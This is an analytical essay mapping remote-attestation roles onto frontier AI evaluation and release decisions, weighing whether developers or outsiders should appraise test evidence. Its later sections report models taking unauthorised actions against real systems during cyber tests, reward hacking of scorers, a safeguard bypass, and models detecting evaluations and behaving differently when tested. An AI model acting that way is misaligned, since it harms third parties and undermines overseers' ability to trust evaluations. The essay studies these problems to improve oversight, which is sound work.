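# Separating the appraisal of frontier AI evaluation evidence from the decisions based on it

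## How remote attestation separates evidence, appraisal and decision

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Often the same company runs the tests, judges what the results show and decides whether to release the model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, the company's own experts assess the risks of its Claude models and draft a report. The chief executive and a designated officer then normally decide both whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. These are separate jobs, and a company could give one to someone else and keep the rest, so the practical question is which, if any, it should give up.

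Computer security already has a vocabulary for dividing up this kind of work. Remote attestation is a family of methods by which one computer checks the condition of another before dealing with it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes these methods in general terms and aims to give existing and future attestation systems a common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical specifications, published it in January 2023 as Request for Comments (RFC) 9334. The IETF community agreed on the document, but its status is informational, which means it is not on the track to becoming an internet standard.

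### Seven roles and two policies

When a laptop requests access to a bank's network, for example, the laptop is the Attester, or evidence producer. It sends Evidence, a set of claims about its own hardware and software, such as its operating system version. A server belonging to the bank's security team is the Verifier, or appraiser. It checks the Evidence against a set of rules and issues an Attestation Result, or verdict. The network switch is the Relying Party, because it opens or blocks the connection based on the verdict.

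An infected laptop could send false claims. Birkholz and colleagues address this by separating the part of the laptop that measures from the part being measured. When the laptop starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the next program in the start-up sequence, before running it. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. Each measurement is signed with a key that the measured software cannot access. Only the first layer, the code in read-only memory, reports on itself, so someone outside the laptop has to vouch for it.

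The laptop's manufacturer does the vouching here, in a fourth role called the Endorser. Three more roles supply the remaining inputs.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Who or what holds it at the bank | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attester (evidence producer) | The laptop | Evidence |
| Verifier (appraiser) | The security team's server | Attestation Result (verdict) |
| Relying Party | The network switch | Access or refusal |
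| Endorser | The laptop's manufacturer | Assurance that the measuring and signing parts work properly |
| Reference Value Provider | The publisher of the operating system | Known-good values to compare with the Evidence |
| Verifier Owner | The security team | Appraisal Policy for Evidence (appraisal criteria) |
| Relying Party Owner | The network team | Appraisal Policy for Attestation Results (decision rule) |

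The last two rows list two policies, each with its own owner. The appraisal criteria govern how the server judges the Evidence, for example by checking whether the signing chip is genuine and whether the software matches the publisher's values. The decision rule governs what the switch does once it has the verdict.

A healthy laptop can therefore still be refused access to a network. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that admits healthy laptops of a given make to its network only if it owns them. If a visitor brings a fully updated laptop to the bank, the verdict is correctly favourable, but the switch refuses the laptop because the bank does not own it. If the bank later decides to admit visitors' laptops, the network team rewrites the decision rule and the security team changes nothing. The bank could also let an outdated laptop onto a guest network without anyone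 having to report it as up to date.

A verdict can be more detailed than pass or fail. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working draft, proposes four grades for each aspect of a device: affirming, warning, contraindicated (explicitly untrustworthy) and none. "None" covers too little evidence for a conclusion, evidence with parts that the appraiser cannot evaluate, and a malfunction of the appraiser. The switch might then admit the laptop, refuse it, or admit it but limit how fast it can send data.

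The same draft suggests that the two policies are not wholly independent. Voit and colleagues restrict the standard grades to differences that could change what a relying party does. They also want each grade explicitly defined, because an appraiser could otherwise attach a lot of raw detail and leave the hard judgement to someone else. The bank's two teams can still write their policies separately, but whoever designs the grades needs some idea of the decisions they will inform.

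Verdicts also go stale, because a laptop can pick up malware a minute after passing. Birkholz and colleagues handle this with time limits. The appraiser accepts the Evidence only if

time of appraisal − time of producing the Evidence < the appraiser's threshold,

and the relying party applies a limit of its own to the interval between the verdict and the moment of access. If the bank chooses five minutes and eight hours, Evidence from 8:58 passes at 9:00, and the verdict remains usable until 17:00. Where the machines' clocks disagree, the appraiser can send the laptop an unpredictable number, which the laptop has to include in its signed Evidence; the signature must then be more recent than the number. No threshold closes the gap completely. It only narrows it to something that the owner of the policy is willing to accept.

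### Two routes for the verdict

Birkholz and colleagues describe two main ways to route the messages. In the passport model, the laptop carries its own verdict, as a traveller carries a passport. The laptop first sends its Evidence to the appraiser, which compares it with the appraisal criteria and returns a signed verdict. The laptop can store this verdict but does not interpret it. The laptop then presents the verdict to the switch, which compares it with the decision rule. Later, the laptop can present the same verdict elsewhere, for instance to the bank's payments server, whose decision rule may be stricter.

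This can fail in three ways:

1. The Evidence does not meet the appraisal criteria, so the appraiser issues no favourable verdict.
2. The verdict does not satisfy the relying party's decision rule, as with the visitor's laptop.
3. The appraiser is out of reach, so there is no new verdict to present.

All three look the same to the user because the connection fails each time, but they need different remedies. In the first case somebody has to repair the laptop, in the second the user has to take the matter up with the network team, and in the third everyone has to wait for the server to come back. A refused connection on its own is therefore poor evidence about the state of the laptop.

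In the background-check model, the switch acts like an employer who contacts a job applicant's former employers. The laptop sends its Evidence to the switch, which forwards it unprocessed to the appraiser. The appraiser applies the appraisal criteria and returns the verdict to the switch, which then applies the decision rule.

Both models involve the same two comparisons under the same two policies, but they differ in who holds the Evidence and the verdict. With a passport, the party under appraisal chooses when to show the verdict, and to whom. With a background check, the relying party receives the verdict directly, whether good or bad, but the Evidence passes through it first and may expose sensitive details. At the bank, withholding a bad verdict would not get a laptop admitted. Birkholz and colleagues make refusal the default, so the switch admits a laptop only on an authentic verdict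 that satisfies the decision rule. Custody of the verdict matters much more where the default is to go ahead unless somebody objects.

### Trust, and who may hold which role

Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness from trust, words that people often use interchangeably. Trustworthiness is a quality of the laptop for which there can be evidence, while trust is a choice the bank makes, which may draw on what it knows of the laptop's trustworthiness. Two banks could accept the same verdict about the same laptop and choose differently because one has more to lose, without either being wrong about the laptop.

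Using an appraiser shifts trust rather than removing the need for it. The switch has to trust the appraiser, so it stores a key for checking the appraiser's signature. For stronger security, the bank can require the appraiser to prove its own condition first. The appraiser relies on the manufacturer's statements about the signing chip. Whoever sends the Evidence has to trust the appraiser with it, since knowing that a device runs a weak version of its software helps an attacker target the device. The bank benefits because the switch needs a relationship with only one appraiser, instead of with every manufacturer whose devices it might encounter.

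Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to hold several of the seven roles, and several entities to share one, in combinations that "can be arbitrary". The appraiser and the relying party may be the same machine. An evidence producer can also be an appraiser. In a large router made up of several units, for example, the main unit can collect Evidence from the others, appraise it and pass on the verdicts. Birkholz and colleagues add in their security advice that anyone who combines roles needs to check that the protections they were counting on still hold "despite the lack of separation", and they leave the method of checking to the implementer.

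RFC 9334 therefore provides terms for the separate roles but no argument for assigning them to separate organizations. A company that produces the evidence, appraises it and acts on the result fits the architecture as well as three independent bodies would. Any argument for moving the appraisal elsewhere has to rest on facts from outside the RFC, such as facts about incentives, expertise or access.

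### Evaluating frontier models

For much of the laptop's Evidence, the bank's appraiser only has to check for a match with a known-good value. Nobody can supply such a value for whether an AI model is "safe enough to release", so evaluators rely on tests of what the model can do and what it tends to do.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model may have a capability that testers fail to draw out, so a high score is better evidence that a model can do something than a low score is that it cannot.

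The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, illustrates the difference between evidence, appraisal and decision. On a virology test, human experts scored 22.0% and Qwen3-Coder, a comparison model, scored 25.7%, plus or minus 8 points. Scores like these are evidence. The conclusion that Code World Model performs in line with the experts is an appraisal. Whether a company should release a model that does as well as experts on such a test is a decision that the scores alone do not settle.

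Alignment evaluations concern a model's tendencies, which researchers call propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) counts biases, personality-like traits and value alignment among them. Propensities need separate tests because ability is a poor guide to behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models resort to unsafe tools and found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its result. Under standard conditions, OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 2.2% and its o4-mini 7.8%. When the testers added pressure, models with low rates like these reached as much as 59.3%.

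Neither kind of test reliably predicts a model's usefulness or risk after release, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evaluation gap". Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, which could hide a dangerous capability until after release. Appraising the results therefore takes a kind of judgement that the bank's server never needs. When Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below a threshold for automating AI research, the company said that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

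Thresholds of this kind come from safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, 11 other companies followed, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the idea. One threshold in Anthropic's current framework is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for it include security controls and filters on what the model will answer. In the RFC's terms, a framework can contain both appraisal criteria and a decision rule. The criteria may be vaguer than the rule, as Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance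 which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Developers report their results in two main forms. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report uses such evidence to support a conclusion about how much risk the developer's models pose. Anthropic's framework requires a risk report every three to six months. Each must cover the models in use on a stated date no more than 30 days before publication, which roughly corresponds to the bank's limit on stale verdicts. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to make its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues ends its makers did not intend. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report then lists limitations and gives an overall assessment. This edition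 downgraded Anthropic's verdict from February, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Under Anthropic's framework, each risk report should also include an explanation of whether, and why, the benefits of the models justify the risks. At the bank, the security team would determine the level of risk, and the network team would decide whether it was justified. A risk report contains both judgments, along with the evidence.

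## Who fills these roles when a frontier model is evaluated

RFC 9334 defines its roles for devices, so applying them to a report on an AI model is an analogy that needs adjusting. The bank's laptop measures its own software and sends its own Evidence, but an AI model does not report on itself. The model corresponds to the measured software, and the test scripts, the graders and the staff who run them correspond to the measuring code. One company often owns all of these, and it has a commercial interest that a signing chip does not.

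*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies the RFC to the signed logs that AI agents keep of their actions. The weakness of these logs is that the software whose integrity is in doubt writes them. Sokolov compares them to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more credible because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Sokolov credits the RFC with separating the appraiser from the relying party in the same way. This is slightly overstated, because the RFC lets one company be both.

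### From test design to release

According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment decisions to risk thresholds that evaluations inform. For example, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its dangerous capability threshold for CB-2, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons.

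**Test design.** A claim that a model is safe begins with a list of ways it could cause harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the next step as designing proxy tasks, which stand in for dangerous work that evaluators cannot carry out for real. Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do that task to do the dangerous work. If the model could cause the same harm another way, it can fail the proxy and still be dangerous. Whoever picks the proxies therefore sets part of the criteria for appraising the evidence.

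**Running.** The evidence producer decides which version of the model to test, which tools to give it and how many attempts to allow. These choices matter because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens can get the same score as one that does not know the answer. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks for reports to explain how evaluators checked for refusals. It also separates claims about what a model can do from claims about how well its safeguards hold, since scores for the two are easy to confuse. For example, when filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, which is evidence about the filters but little evidence of what Fable 5 could do without them.

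**Scoring.** Scoring a multiple-choice test against an answer key is measurement. When experts grade a long laboratory plan, they must judge how good it is, so some of the appraisal happens before the official appraiser sees the results. A score can also be too high. OpenAI warns in its guidance of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scorer without showing the ability being tested.

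**Interpretation.** The appraiser next judges what the scores show about the capability. Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind a reassuring answer: the evaluators considered all the relevant threats, the proxies were valid, and the testers drew out the model's full ability. They thought these might be justifiable for misuse by people, since evaluators can ask what a malicious person could get out of the model. For harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, they saw no way in 2024 to justify the third assumption.

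Even a sound score does not by itself show how much risk a model poses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why. Evaluators design most tests to be repeatable and comparable across models, under simplified conditions, but actual harm depends on attackers who adapt and on many steps between the model's answer and the damage. Experts often fill this gap with their own estimates, and Jackson and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on these moves the uncertainty into subjective judgement.

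**Threshold.** Next, the appraiser compares the interpreted evidence with the threshold. For Mythos 5 and CB-2, Anthropic called the result "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. The label "below the threshold" covers both this result and that of a model nowhere near the threshold. On the four-grade scale that Voit and colleagues propose for devices, this result might be graded "warning" and an earlier model's "affirming".

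**Release.** Finally, the relying party applies its decision rule, which may allow release, allow it with extra safeguards, or forbid it. When the evidence is weak, the outcome depends heavily on the rule's default. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators stop development if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot justify its assumptions. Like the bank's rule, this makes refusal the default. A rule that blocks release only when the appraiser finds that the model has crossed a threshold would instead allow release in doubtful cases.

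### Who holds each role in 2026

Outsiders already do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. Anthropic cites tests run by METR, a non-profit evaluator, to support its own assessment of how much its models speed up AI research. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff work on site at OpenAI, an arrangement known as an embedded assessment. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI still produces the evidence, but Transluce examines the tests used to produce it, so Transluce partly fills the role of the Endorser, who in the laptop case vouches for the parts that do the measuring.

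AI evaluation seldom gives that job to anyone in particular, which can lead to harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. A third party responsible for certifying the test environment might have found the fault before Claude used the connection.

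| Role | Who usually holds it in 2026 | Who else could |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence producer | The developer's evaluation staff, sometimes with tests from outside partners | METR, AISI or another evaluator running its own tests |
| Endorser | Nobody separate; the developer or the test's builder vouches for the set-up | An outside body that inspects test environments |
| Reference Value Provider | Benchmark builders and the human experts or older models that supply comparison scores | A standards body that maintains shared baselines |
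| Appraiser | The developer's experts, who write its system cards and risk reports | Embedded assessors, a public institute or an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body with a licence or mandate to assess AI systems |
| Owner of the appraisal criteria | The developer, through its safety framework | A regulator, a standards body or an association of evaluators |
| Relying party | The developer's leadership for release; customers for their own purchases | A regulator with power over releases, or an insurer |
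| Owner of the decision rule | The developer, through the same framework; each customer for its own purchases | A legislature or regulator; each insurer for its own policies |

The table doesn't show that a company can also divide a role internally. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, but gave that text to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical staff more broadly. It also planned to show the text to some external reviewers and to ask everyone who saw it whether the redactions were appropriate.

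### Combinations that create conflicts

A developer that appraises its own evidence may read a bad result too generously. A more ordinary risk is that its staff stop looking once the result seems acceptable. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three of the security-test incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set the scan had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The first scan had relied on a search by an AI agent because there was so much material and the company wanted to disclose quickly. There is no sign that the company slanted that scan, but it found the gap when it had to prepare its evidence for somebody else.

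Sometimes a model helps to grade itself. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that the company had previously used a variant of its prior frontier model to question new models and judge the transcripts, to avoid self-grading. For Mythos Preview, it used both the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. The score trends were consistent with either model, so Anthropic found no evidence of favouritism. This is reassuring about this one audit, but the comparison would not reveal a blind spot that the two models share.

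Outside bodies can also end up appraising their own work. In nine of 43 runs of AISI's security tests of Mythos 5, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it did for all such tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside an investigation by AISI. Anthropic was appraising a model it had trained, and AISI was appraising behaviour in a test it had set up, so having both accounts is better than having either alone.

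When the evidence producer also controls the appraisal criteria, it can choose a test that it expects to support its claim. Because the claim is that the model *cannot* do something, a harder test suits the producer. For example, a developer might require the model to complete a long procedure without help, when a real attacker could step in wherever the model gets stuck. It could also put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities. A developer could make either choice without being dishonest, and both are hard to spot in the final scores. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions, with reasons, for outside experts to review. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe preferred that developers produce at least a baseline account of the risks and that external evaluators challenge or extend it with information of their own.

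A company that both owns the criteria and relies on the verdict can change the criteria to allow a launch. The pressure to do so is greatest when the results are in and the release date is close. If the threshold is vague, the company can interpret it more narrowly instead of rewriting it. At the bank, the network team cannot clear a queue of visitors by redefining "up to date", because the security team owns that definition. Criteria do sometimes need to change, for instance when a test turns out to contain errors, so a change does not prove bad faith, but it is much easier to defend if the company made it before seeing the results.

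The last combination is an appraiser who is also a paid adviser. Jackson and colleagues treat it as obvious that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. An adviser that failed a safeguard it had helped design would be criticising its own advice, and might lose its next contract. They suggest drawing evaluators from a pool, and cite independent verification and validation as an established way to keep checking structurally separate. The boundary between appraising and advising is not always clear. Transluce intends to share its insights with OpenAI as well as the public, which is sensible, but if OpenAI rebuilt its tests on Transluce's suggestions, Transluce would be a less independent judge of the new tests.

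### Money, reputation, speed and belief

These conflicts differ in their motives and their remedies. The most familiar motive is money. A developer earns revenue from releasing a model, and an evaluator may depend on the developer's fees. Paying the evaluator from a common fund would reduce that dependence, but the developer would still have a financial interest in the release.

Reputation can bias an appraiser who has no financial stake. A team that has called a model safe has a reason to interpret later evidence favorably. An evaluator known for uncovering dangers may be biased the other way, since alarming findings attract more attention. Having different people do the second appraisal helps with this problem, but changing who pays for it does not.

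Rushing an evaluation makes it less reliable even when everyone involved wants an accurate verdict. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored use, and that a short review could hardly reproduce the long tasks that worried the company. An independent reviewer with the same 24 hours would have faced the same difficulty.

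Prior beliefs are harder to remove than financial interests. People who join a developer may do so because they think it is more careful than its rivals, and people who join an evaluator may do so because they think developers are reckless. Each group can read an ambiguous result in good faith and reach the verdict it expected. Declarations of financial interest would not reveal these beliefs, so a mixed panel is probably a better safeguard. Showing how much any of these motives shifts actual verdicts would take evidence beyond who fills each role.

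### Where the analogy fails

With no known-good value for a safe model, evaluators sample its behaviour, and a sample can miss things. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. The chance that 100 test runs all look clean is

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90,

so the evaluators would probably see nothing. If they ran 300 tests and all were clean, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At a rate of 1%, a model that handles a million tasks a day would still do the dangerous thing 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use, which is often the weakest assumption of all.

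Appraisers can disagree about why a model behaved as it did in an evaluation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agreed after the July incident that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. The two explanations lead to opposite expectations about how the models will behave after release.

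Attestation in the literal sense can settle the narrow question of whether the model that ran is the one somebody tested. Sokolov tried this with a software imitation of a security chip. The appraiser compared a measurement standing in for the model with a stored value, and reported "Contested" when Sokolov swapped in a different measurement. It also rejected a forged record of what the agent had done. A real guarantee would need real hardware, and even then a match would show only that the model was the tested one, not that the tests were any good.

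A deeper difference is whether the thing being measured can mislead whoever measures it. Birkholz and colleagues require a laptop to collect its claims so that the measured part "cannot lie to the Attesting Environment about its trustworthiness properties". The laptop does this by measuring each program before running it, when the program cannot react. Evaluators learn what a model can do mainly by running it, so the model takes part in the measurement and may recognise that it is being tested.

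Recent models very often recognise that they are being evaluated. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's figure is closer to a measure of how often the model acted on that suspicion. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of its automated audits, and a judge looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met that standard, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell which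 way to correct the verdict.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so the correction is not always in the direction one would expect. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

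*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with a more worrying result. Peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. The result may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line hinted at what the test was measuring as well as revealing that it was a test.

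Test awareness also gives appraisers an excuse for bad results, because a model that attacks a person it believes is simulated might spare a real one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse by recreating the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

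Developers can respond by collecting evidence in more than one way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limitations. None of them restores the laptop's guarantee, so the appraiser of an AI model has to judge how much information the model had about the test as well as how it behaved.

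### How verdicts go stale

Freshness in the RFC covers more than the time limits in the previous section. A verdict is fresh if the Evidence still reflects the device's current state and the appraiser used the latest criteria, endorsements and known-good values. A verdict on an AI model can become stale in all of these ways. The developer may update the model, connect it to new tools or change its filters. Evaluators may discover a flaw in a test. Better techniques for drawing out abilities can also make an old low score misleading, even though the model has not changed.

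New evidence about behaviour can have the same effect. In its August risk report, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low" because the incidents in security tests had made it less certain. The incident that its first scan had missed dated from January, so evidence for a less confident verdict had been in the company's records for months.

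A stale verdict should not count as a bad one. Sokolov gives it a separate label, "Expired", which the appraiser in the experiment returned when Sokolov replayed an old measurement. An expired verdict means that nobody currently vouches for the model and that it needs to be appraised again. The Institute for Security and Technology draws a stronger conclusion from Mythos Preview, arguing that control should rely less on testing before deployment and more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

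The experts in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on how often to repeat the appraisal, but they generally thought that a fixed calendar was not enough. Plausible triggers for a new appraisal included a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a fresh test result and the failure of an assumption behind the earlier verdict. A new appraisal is more useful if the relying party can still act on it. The bank's switch can block the laptop's next connection, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it. If the developer has let people download the model, their copies will keep working whatever the new verdict is.

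## The view that developers should appraise their own evidence

Developers do nearly all appraisal today, and one reason to leave it with them is that they are usually the first to know when a change to a model has made an earlier conclusion about it invalid. They know which tests have become too easy for the model and what has gone wrong since the last report, and an outsider would have to learn most of this from them.

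### Why a developer might be the best judge

Inside knowledge can change a score considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking exercises when its harness preserved important context as a task grew longer. (A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work.) Testers who left that feature out would have underrated the model. Some evidence exists only inside the company, such as records of how much its researchers rely on the model.

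But outside evaluators also find problems. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers discounted the successes in which the model had exploited the scoring. AISI found a single attack method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI now advises outside evaluators on drawing out its models' abilities and gives them records of the models' reasoning where they need them. If a developer can share its knowledge in this way, that knowledge is a reason for it to help produce the evidence, but not to be the only judge of it.

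Working closely on a system doesn't guarantee that a developer will notice its faults either. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. To its credit, the company disclosed the gap itself.

A better argument for self-appraisal is that testing methods change quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* describes the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature, with little scientific consensus for researchers to draw on. The Forum is an industry body and has an interest in saying so, but the tests do become outdated quickly. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated: its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between strong models. If a law had required those tests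 a year earlier, developers would by then have been running them to little purpose.

Even rules that a company sets for itself can hinder its work. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and concluded that the delay had improved the work. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing staff. The change may well have been sensible, but a company that merely found its deadline inconvenient would have made the same change. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also defended later, larger changes to the company's policy as necessary for flexibility.

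Developers can also argue that some evidence should stay secret. Publishing a test about explosives or pathogens may help someone make a weapon, and test questions that leak into training data make later scores hard to trust. The Forum suggests publishing some of the questions and holding back the rest. Anthropic lists trade secrets, privacy and legal duties as further reasons to redact a risk report. These are reasons not to publish evidence, but they don't rule out letting outsiders judge it. Anthropic commits to showing the complete report to at least 200 employees, and in a formal external review it would redact only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. An outside appraiser who agreed to confidentiality could therefore see almost everything.

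Outside appraisal also gives a developer someone to blame if a model that was cleared later does serious harm. A developer that made the judgement alone has no such excuse, and so has a strong reason to get it right. This argument depends on the developer bearing the consequences of its mistakes. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed what any company is able to pay, and most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision, so the principle that those who bear the harm should judge doesn't clearly favour developers.

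### Who writes the thresholds and who signs off

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose any changes to it, including to its thresholds. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The company's experts draft risk reports, and colleagues look for weaknesses in them. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether to approve each report and share their decision with the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust need to give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

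The same officer therefore helps to propose the appraisal criteria, interprets them, approves the appraisal and approves the release. At the bank, this would be like one person running both the security team and the network team. Anthropic has some checks on the officer. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct. About once a year a third party reviews whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the verdicts were right.

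OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide the work in a similar way. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. As of 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels". Both companies write their own thresholds, and outsiders mainly contribute tests.

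Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI measured what companies promise on paper, including roles that might let somebody inside challenge management. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. On having a dedicated executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The median for this criterion was 0%. Seven of the 12 developers scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

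These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a lively internal culture but a thin document would score badly. Scoring also required some subjective judgement, and the study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Even so, the study weakens the argument from immature methods. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best practice among its peers on each criterion. The result was only 39% for risk analysis, as one might expect where the science is young, but 75% for governance, against a median of 20%. Other industries have long had auditors and risk officers, and a developer can appoint them without waiting for better tests.

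### When an outsider reviews the developer's case

The view is easier to defend if the developer writes the case and an outsider publishes a review of it. The developer contributes what it knows, and readers learn whether someone with access to the evidence was persuaded. Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and the ways these can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work for such companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, who then has 30 days to comment on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and the redactions.

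METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times. The first review, in October 2025, was part of a practice run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by two of its own researchers and an outside review by METR, which agreed that the risk was low (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. That review has two versions, one for the report's February 11 text and one for a revision METR received on March 3.

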